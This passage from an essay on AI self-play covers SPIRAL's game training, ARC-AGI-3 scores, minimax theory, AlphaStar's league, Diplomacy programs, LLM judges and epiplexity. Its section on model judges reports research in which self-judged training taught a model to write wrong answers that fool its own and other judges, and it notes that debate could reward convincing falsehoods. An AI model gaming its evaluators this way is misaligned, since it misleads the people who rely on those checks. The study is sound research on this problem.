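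AdA is also weaker evidence about self-play than about practice. Its challenges came largely from a big pool of tasks and a curriculum that selected those of suitable difficulty, whereas AlphaGo Zero's came from an equally strong opponent. Rivals mattered more in XLand, but the range of generated games changed along with them, so it is hard to say how much of the agents' breadth of skill came from the rivals.

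### From three-card poker to mathematics

Language models provide evidence that skill at games carries over to problems quite unlike games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made pretrained models play simple games against themselves, then tested them mostly on mathematics. The games were tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with three cards and a single round of betting.

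At each turn the model reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. One set of weights plays both sides. The winner gets a result R of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Since many games favour one side, the training method keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and works out

A = R − b

As in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a positive A makes what the model wrote more likely. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4 and the other player −0.4. A win by the first player then has an A of 0.6, and a win by the second has an A of 1.4, because winning is harder for the second player. Without subtracting each player's average, the models stopped writing any reasoning before their moves after about 200 training steps.

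The main experiments ran for 400 steps with 128 samples per step, far fewer than the millions of games used to train AlphaGo Zero. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AMC, like AIME, is an American school mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems.

| Training on games | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of eight tests |
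|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 34.0 |
| Imitating experts at Kuhn poker | 74.0 | 11.0 | 48.6 | 37.4 |
| Imitating experts at all three games | 74.2 | 13.7 | 51.1 | 39.7 |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker | 76.4 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 43.4 |
| Self-play at all three games | 78.2 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 44.5 |

The "experts" were a larger model from the same family, which had supplied 25,000 games. Self-play raised the average by 10.5 points, while imitating those games raised it by 5.7. Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. The results were much worse because the models learned to exploit one opponent's habits. These controls are sensible, and they suggest that an improving opponent helps.

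It is less clear what the models learned. Training on Kuhn poker alone accounts for 9.4 of the 10.5 points, though there is very little to learn from a game with three cards. The same training also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers law, biology and many other subjects, from 47.2% to 57.7%. Playing poker doesn't teach biology, so the model must have learned its biology in pretraining. The most likely explanation is that the games gave it practice in using what it already knew, by reasoning at greater length, going through cases, and finishing with a definite answer.

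The differences between models mostly fit this. Base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions, gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had that training, gained only 2.0 points. But a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already learned to reason at length also improved. Liu and colleagues found examples of the models reasoning in the same ways in games and in mathematics, such as by calculating expected values. They looked for these examples after the training had worked, so the examples show how skill might have carried over but are weak evidence that it did so in that way.

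Games without an opponent seem to help too. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier project, ViGaL, in which practice at single-agent visual games also improved mathematical reasoning. In a later experiment, the language model did not play at all. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a separate program for each of several board games, using self-play and tree search as MuZero does. They recorded each program's chosen moves, the alternatives it considered and the opponent's likely replies, checked each record by replaying it in the real game, and turned the records into written explanations.

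A language model trained on these explanations raised its average score across six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%. Its win rate on board games left out of the training rose from 15% to 45%. Self-play still produced the expertise, but the language model acquired it only through the explanations. In SPIRAL, imitation had been clearly inferior to self-play. The results may differ because Molfetta and colleagues gave their model a checked account of why each move was better than the alternatives, whereas the games in SPIRAL came from another language model and had no such check.

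The two experiments are not fully independent, since both got their main results with Qwen3-4B-Base, and Molfetta and colleagues note that the size of the gain depends on the model. The gains are also modest in absolute terms. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, self-play raised the model's score from about three correct answers to about six. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model trained for far longer, gained much more on that competition by training on questions with checkable answers. Training directly on mathematics still looks like the better way to improve a model's mathematics.

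SPIRAL therefore gives some support to the claim that skill at games carries over to other problems, but only in models already trained on a great deal of human writing. A network that started with random weights would not learn what a prime number is by playing tic-tac-toe, however long it played.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Chollet's definition requires a test that nobody can prepare for. He designed the ARC-AGI series of tests for this purpose, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, guess what counts as success, and plan. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the test, the games assume only "core knowledge", the basic understanding nearly all people share of things like objects.

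The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level,

score = (actions a human needed / actions the program needed)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A program that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that the program solved some levels but used far more actions than the baseline. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

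The scores then rose quickly. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation announced on 4 December. Each month is when ARC Prize listed the model.

| Listed in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own set-up | With the developer's adapter |
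|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

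Memory had also affected an earlier result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, provided that any customer can use them and the developer did not create them for the test, but ruled out harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark.

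In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness written by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score depended on people having worked out the first game themselves.

However, a more general harness can raise scores a great deal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the team reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better score. Even so, models that seemed to lack intelligence in early 2026 were probably held back partly by poor memory and method.

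Researchers disagree about how far these scores measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define intelligence so narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles. The scoring also counts only actions within the game and leaves out all earlier training, which Chollet's own formula puts in the denominator.

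That training may have included similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that developers' training data grew to target the earlier ARC tests, and Anthropic built Opus 5 after the new format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's score on the new test with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there too, but by much less. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot identify the data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning.

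### Why self-play cannot take the credit

As with the new mathematical proofs, nobody outside the companies knows how much self-play contributed to the rise from under 1% to 81% in eight months. A supporter of self-play would hope to see such a gain, but Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's. The company could have used human data, by paying people to label useful actions and mistakes in similar puzzles. It could have used reinforcement learning on thousands of generated games, which would not be self-play because ARC-AGI-3's games have no opponent. Or it could have used a form of self-play in which one copy of the model invented games for another to solve. Broader pretraining and better handling of memory would also help, and any of these methods could produce the same score.

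To isolate the effect of self-play, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, identical except that only one used self-play, and test both on games from a designer who had never seen the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no such comparison for the models in the table.

Outsiders can learn more from the foundation's open competition, whose winners have to release their solutions. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria, finished second, 1.40 points behind, according to its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). It publishes its models, training code and test methods. Other researchers could remove one ingredient at a time from such a system to see which ones its score depends on.

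## Whether self-play works without a zero-sum game

Go, chess and the small games that improved language models' mathematics are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most human activity is different, because people teach, trade and write laws, usually in groups and often with no winner. Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, but that guarantee no longer holds once a third player joins or the two players can both gain.

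### The minimax guarantee

John von Neumann proved the guarantee in 1928. Let U(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. A strategy may involve chance, such as "play rock a third of the time". If each player has finitely many moves and plans to choose from, then

max over x [min over y U(x, y)] = min over y [max over x U(x, y)] = v

The left side is what the first player earns on average when she reveals her strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. The right side is what she earns on average when the opponent has to reveal his first. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, so a player with the right strategy loses nothing by revealing it and will earn at least v on average against anyone. In a balanced game v is 0, so she won't lose on average.

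Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1 and a loss scores −1. A player who announces that she will always play rock loses every game to an opponent who plays paper. If she announces that she will choose at random, playing each option a third of the time, she averages 0 whatever her opponent does.

A program that has found an optimal strategy for a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need to have played its opponent, or any human, before. It also doesn't matter which optimal strategy it found. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. According to lecture slides by Karolina Drabent, all equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game have the same value and their strategies are interchangeable. Two programs trained separately could therefore learn different optimal strategies, and each would still get its equilibrium value when they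 played each other.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. In practice, KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a superhuman program can still be far from optimal. Optimal play is also cautious, so it can miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability wins only a third of the games, though a player who noticed the pattern could win every game by playing paper.

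### Going in circles

A program can also play itself forever without getting closer to an optimal strategy. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program trains only against the one before it. The first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors and the fourth goes back to rock. Each new version beats its predecessor every time, so a chart of those wins would look like steady progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

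One cure, called fictitious play, is to train each new version against all the earlier ones equally. The second version still learns paper. The third faces one rock and one paper, so it plays paper too, which wins once and draws once. If each version switches to a new move whenever two moves are equally good, the record grows like this:

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per game |
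|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.003 |

The last column assumes the program picks one of its past versions at random for each game. The newest version always makes the same move, so it is as easy to beat as ever. Only the average over all versions approaches the optimal strategy.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. Its units counter each other much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that even fictitious play did not produce strong agents there, so the team built a league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe its members:

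- Three main agents try to beat everyone. They play each other and past members of the league, most often the ones that beat them.
- Three main exploiters play only the current main agents, to expose their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

These twelve agents trained for 44 days. Frozen copies of them regularly joined the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

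In smaller experiments without exploiters, the team compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows how well an agent did against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| The current version | 1,519 | 46% |
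| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat old opponents. Agents trained by fictitious play could still beat them but learned slowly, presumably because they spent so much time playing weak ones. Mixing the two methods produced agents that learned quickly and could still beat old opponents, and adding both types of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824. Later, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* improved the exploiters by giving them specific goals.

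However, every agent in the league began by imitating human games. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached only 149 Elo, compared with 418 for the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps before it learns who won. If it has learned to fight with ground units, its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft make it lose more often, so it stops using them. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but AlphaStar is good evidence only that self-play can cope with cycles, not that it can work without human data.

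### Why Go needed no league

AlphaGo Zero needed only one opponent, its own best version. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have very different strengths and weaknesses. The shape narrows again near the top, where style matters less.

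The middle can be enormous. Two Go players could use their opening stones as a code to identify themselves, look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and have the other resign. Half the board can hold at least 1,000 bits of this code, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the one before. No person would play like this, but a learning program could.

Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3 by 3 board. They then simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies. Almost all populations above a critical size reached the best strategies, but in an artificial game designed to be purely cyclic, no population was large enough.

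"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" concludes that tree search or imitation of humans can start a program at a higher level of skill, where it needs fewer different opponents. This fits AlphaGo Zero, which had search, and AlphaStar, which had human games but still needed a league of opponents. However, the evidence for full-sized Go is indirect, and all the games studied were two-player and zero-sum.

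### Dividing ten coins

The ultimatum game is about the simplest game in which an agent trained by self-play can do well against copies of itself but badly with people. One player, the divider, proposes how to share ten coins. The other, the receiver, accepts or refuses, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

A receiver rewarded only in coins learns to accept one coin, because one is better than none. The divider then learns to offer one coin and keep nine. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so they have reached an equilibrium, and more self-play will not move them from it.

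People often refuse an offer of one coin out of ten. *The ultimatum game take it or leave it* attributes this to an innate bias towards equal treatment, though it suggests that people may accept a smaller share when the coins are real money. Suppose someone refuses anything below three coins. The program that earned nine coins from its copies earns nothing from her, while one that had learned her minimum would offer three and keep seven. The program can't learn that minimum through self-play, because its copies never refuse.

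The game also has other equilibria. If the receiver refuses anything below five coins, the divider's best offer is five. But if a divider who has learned to offer one coin meets a receiver who insists on five, both leave with nothing. Strategies from different equilibria are no longer interchangeable, so how well a program does with a new partner can depend on who it trained with.

### Partners who have never met

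This can happen even when the players have the same goal. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints. One pair of programs might learn that a hint about colour means "play this card now", and another pair that it means "keep this card". Each pair could play very well together, but a player from one would play badly with a player from the other. In Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen, pairs can similarly learn conflicting habits about who steps aside and who fetches the plates.

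Suppose a game has ten such conventions with two options each, and every training run settles each at random. Programs from two separate runs would agree on all ten in one of 1,024 pairings on average, though each program works perfectly with a copy of itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues cite experiments in which programs trained by plain self-play played Hanabi poorly with people. They add that if the players could talk, a program trained from scratch would almost certainly not learn English. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the game makes English better than any other code. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions studies of Hanabi and Overcooked but covers only non-cooperative games, where self-play has had its famous successes.

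### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The clearest test comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so rivals have to cooperate to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must guess each other's intentions from their moves.

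In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play, starting from random weights. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules as the full game. In 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 78% of the points after an adjustment for luck.

They then trained DORA for the seven-player game. To compare two programs, they put one copy of the first at a table with six copies of the second. If the programs were equally good, the single copy would score a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot combines human data with search. The "human-started" program trained first on human games, then improved by self-play.

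| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate run | 7.5% or 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started | 2.2% |

DORA easily beat any outsider that joined a table of its copies, but it scored below par among SearchBots. Even two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starts did badly at each other's tables, which is why that row has two figures. One would expect this if each run had produced its own conventions. But DORA scored 22.8% against DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people, so it had learned a good deal that works at other tables. These opponents only resembled people, so the results do not measure how DORA would do against real people.

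Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, since the players share a fixed total of points. But the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to it, because two players can gain together at a third's expense. Self-play can still succeed without that guarantee, as it did at six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate.

Starting from human games helps, but further self-play can drift away from the way people play. Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with Diplodocus, which plans its moves using an adjusted reward:

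adjusted reward = expected reward − λ × distance from human play

The distance measures how far the program's move probabilities differ from those of a network trained to imitate people, and λ sets the weight given to this difference. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and B 20%, although B's expected reward is 0.1 higher. Once planning converges, the odds of B against A are (0.2 / 0.8) × e^(0.1/λ). The program plays B 22% of the time when λ is 1, 40% when it is 0.1, and almost always when it is 0.01. Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values and uses a low λ for its own moves. It therefore predicts fairly human moves from the others and searches for the best reply.

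Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game pitting one program against six people. Both versions averaged more points than anyone else who played more than two games. Meta's next Diplomacy program, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. It learned to negotiate from messages that people had sent in earlier games. Self-play made these programs stronger, but they learned which customs to follow from human data.

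### When a model is the judge

The game Diplomacy has a score, but an essay or a housing policy has no winner or answer key, so developers often ask a language model to judge it. *From Self-Play to AGI* (2026) suggests getting feedback on smaller questions, such as whether an essay's argument is focused, but warns that a program may learn to please its evaluators.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how serious this can be. Zhou used school mathematics problems because their known answers could be used to check the judge. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered each problem and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou also kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning.

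Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers, although only 21% were correct. After two rounds, it accepted 94%, but only 20% were correct. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient, so training on the judge's reward caused the rise in acceptance. The wrong answers the judge accepted had become shorter on average, so the model was not just padding them.

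Other judges were fooled too, even though the model had never trained against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Unanimous verdict of three model families | 44% | 55% |

A short calculation shows when this is most dangerous. If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then

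judge's pass rate − true accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment that limit was about 0.8, and the gap reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, it answered about 84% correctly on a related test, and the gap was only 0.09. The main result comes from small models, under conditions chosen to expose the problem. But self-play is supposed to take a program into subjects it has not mastered, where its accuracy would be low and the gap could be large.

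Zhou prevented the inflation entirely by training with a judge that had to commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was judging. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer while looking at the other one. But the method depends on comparing two answers that should be identical. Two good housing policies may have almost nothing in common, so a difference between the judge's policy and the one it was judging would be little evidence that either was bad.

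Running code does not entirely remove the need for judgement. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026), the researchers first taught a model that "at most 7" means "less than 7". The model then wrote problems along with programs to calculate the answers, and trained on those of its own solutions that matched. Its programs contained the same mistake, so they produced wrong answers, and after training the model was right at most 3% of the time on questions where the difference mattered. When the answers came from programs written by an unaffected model, this rose to between 23% and 58%. Proof checkers such as Lean also can't detect that a problem has been misstated. For a policy, most of the work may be deciding what the goal means.

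### Debate and varied populations

One approach is to turn tasks that are not zero-sum into contests. In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. This gives the model an equal opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. A judge who would miss a false statistic in a housing policy may notice it when the other side points it out.

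The minimax guarantee then applies to winning the debate, which is the same as being right only if the judge tends to favour the truth when both sides argue as well as they can. If a convincing falsehood beats a complicated truth, self-play will train the models to argue the falsehood. Zhou cites some evidence for debate, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weak judges supervised stronger models better through debate than through "consultancy", where a single model argues for an answer. This shows that an opponent can help, but not how well a judge would do after models had trained against it for millions of rounds.

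Another approach is to train with a varied population, as AlphaStar did. In a cooperative game, the program practises with many partners that have different habits, so that it learns to adapt to new partners. In 2021 Strouse and colleagues did this in Overcooked without any human data. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that such methods had had some success in simplified settings, but they knew of none that could compete with people in large collaborative environments.

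Using a population of judges has worked less well so far. Zhou trained a model against the unanimous verdict of three judges from different model families, but this did not solve the problem. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers produced by self-play, when about 497 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Adding more judges of this kind would help only if some of them rejected the plausible errors that the others accept.

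## Whether computation can replace observation of the world

A judge that shares a program's mistakes cannot correct them, so the correction must come from another source. In Go, that source is the rules, which determine everything there is to know about the game. They give the score of every finished position. The value of a position one move from the end is the score after the player's best last move, and the values of earlier positions can be calculated the same way, back to the empty board. A short program could do this for every position, but it would need vastly more time than any computer will ever have.

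A program can't work out the boiling point of a new compound from the rules of Go alone, or how often a foreign court's judges side with tenants. Suppose the compound boils at 80°C in one world and at 95°C in another, and Go has the same rules in both. A program that has only those rules will give the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, expresses this as the data processing inequality:

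I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

By the data processing inequality, I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X), where W is a fact about the world, X is what the learner starts with, Y is anything it computes from X, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If W is the boiling point of water and X is the rules of Go, then I(W;X) is 0, because the rules reveal nothing about the boiling point. I(W;Y) must then also be 0, even after a billion games.

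### How AlphaGo Zero learned so much from so little

The same theory makes the success of self-play look puzzling, because a deterministic computation (one that involves no chance) cannot increase information in Shannon's sense. Yet Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while the network that AlphaZero trains from them has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Training does use random choices, but computers normally generate "random" numbers with a deterministic formula.

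Shannon's theory doesn't account for how long a computation takes. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. The number determines which primes they are, so in Shannon's sense nobody learns anything from being told that they are 89 and 97. But finding them takes some work, and for the product of two 300-digit primes, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer finish in a human lifetime. Being told those primes would therefore help anyone who needed them.

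The rules of Go imply the value of every position, but nobody can calculate most of these values directly. After millions of games of self-play, a network can estimate them in an instant. It can't learn a liquid's boiling point from those games, because the rules of Go don't imply one.

### Measuring what a limited learner can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this kind of learning, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider every program that could predict some data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

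length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / probability that P gives to X)

The second part is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the winning program, the first part is the epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this much time can find. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, everything that still looks random to that learner.

Take three sequences of 10,000 bits, with invented figures for the best program in each case:

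| Data | Length of program (epiplexity) | Bits left to record (entropy) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| English text in code | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

A learner can learn little from the first two, because one is too simple and the other has no pattern. A longer program is worthwhile for the text because it saves more bits than its extra length adds.

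Computation alone can create data of all three kinds. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that all change together according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a given row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

| Rule | What each cell becomes | Epiplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
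| 30 | The same as its left neighbour, or the opposite if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Almost none | Highest |
| 54 | The opposite of what it was if either neighbour is on, otherwise unchanged | High | Medium |

Rule 15 only shifts and inverts the row, so the models mastered it quickly. They made no progress on Rule 30 but kept improving on Rule 54 during training. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and a model can still learn how these shapes behave even if it cannot work through all the steps.

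In a second experiment with Rule 54, some models wrote out intermediate rows before the answer. Once they had enough computing power, this became the better method and epiplexity suddenly fell, probably because the models had learned the simple rule and no longer needed information about the shapes. Similarly, the best chess or Go player with unlimited time is a short program that searches every line of play, but a player with limited time needs a large network that stores many patterns.

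Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can find, but not whether that structure is useful for anything else. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, records of human chess games and small pictures, and found the most epiplexity in text and the least in pictures. This fits the breadth that language models get from text. But a program could learn a great deal from the cellular automaton Rule 54 and still know nothing about courts of law. A learner can also run out of new structure. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model on its own questions for 15 rounds, and its accuracy peaked in the fourth.

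### How much do known rules imply?

Subjects differ greatly in how much a learner could work out from rules that people already know.

| Field | What the rules imply | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every theorem that follows from the axioms | Which questions people care about |
| Programming | What a given program will do | What its users want |
| Engineering | How an ideal bridge carries a given load | The soil, flaws in the steel, how people use the bridge |
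| Biology | In principle, how molecules interact | Which genes and species evolution happened to produce |
| Social life | Very little | Laws, customs, prices, what people have promised each other |

Self-play should therefore be most useful in mathematics and programming, which is also where language models have gained most from practice.

Whether a learner can compute a fact instead of observing it also depends on what the learner knows. A program that knew quantum mechanics could in principle calculate the boiling point that a Go program cannot, but the calculation may be too long to carry out. Finzi and colleagues think simulating the natural world from the basic laws of physics would take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. For such an observer, measuring something is often easier than calculating it from those laws.

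Knowing the laws is also not enough to predict a particular event. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, are chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues had a language model predict the system's state so far ahead that a small error would grow about ten trillion times. The model did almost equally well whether or not it was given the starting state. It had learned which states are common, much as someone can know a country's climate without knowing whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

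Protein folding shows that learning from observation can work better than computation alone, even when the rules are known. Silver and Hassabis suggested it in 2017 as a target for methods like AlphaGo Zero's. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that chemists knew the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but there were far too many possible shapes to search. The article suggested that a program might train itself by treating folding as a game. DeepMind's AlphaFold later greatly improved predictions of these shapes, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured.

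### Simulators and learned world models

A program can practise in a simulator without observing the real world, but the simulator's knowledge has to come from somewhere. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that learns about financial crises from a simulator whose code it has never seen. What the program learns is new to it, but the people who wrote the simulator had already put that knowledge there. If the program also had the code, there might be almost nothing left to learn. In a simulator like Go, however, a learner that has the rules still has an enormous calculation to do.

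Handwritten simulators fall short in robotics. In 2018 Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that self-play had succeeded only where researchers could simulate the world perfectly. Her simulators captured basic physics but not the details of contact between surfaces, so her robots had to practice in the real world even to screw on a bottle cap. Simulators have since improved, and robotics researchers also commonly vary friction, weight and delays at random during training, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. But they usually choose that range by measuring real robots.

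Another option is for a neural network to learn the simulator from recordings. Researchers call such a network a world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They trained it in three stages:

1. The world model watched recorded play and learned to predict what the screen would show after each mouse or keyboard action.
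2. The agent learned to imitate the recorded players, and another part of the network learned to predict rewards.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, which generated the consequences of its actions. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the way it had learned to play by imitation.

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 actions, without playing the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to do so. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated) notes that the agent's world model was trained on 2,500 hours of people playing the game. Practice inside that model improved on the players' strategies, but the information about what happens when someone hits a rock with a pickaxe came from the recordings.

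The earlier Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, but it still had to observe the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 found them within 100 million steps of playing the game itself, which is about 58 days at Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps a second.

DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a much wider range of worlds. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), its developers hope for a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in physical surroundings. Move 37 was a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that astonished professional players. DeepMind has already tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds, by giving it goals to pursue inside Genie 3. The knowledge in such models also comes from recordings. Google DeepMind (2024) described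 the training data of the previous version, Genie 2, as a large collection of videos. In September 2025, Hafner and colleagues wrote that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their value for training agents.

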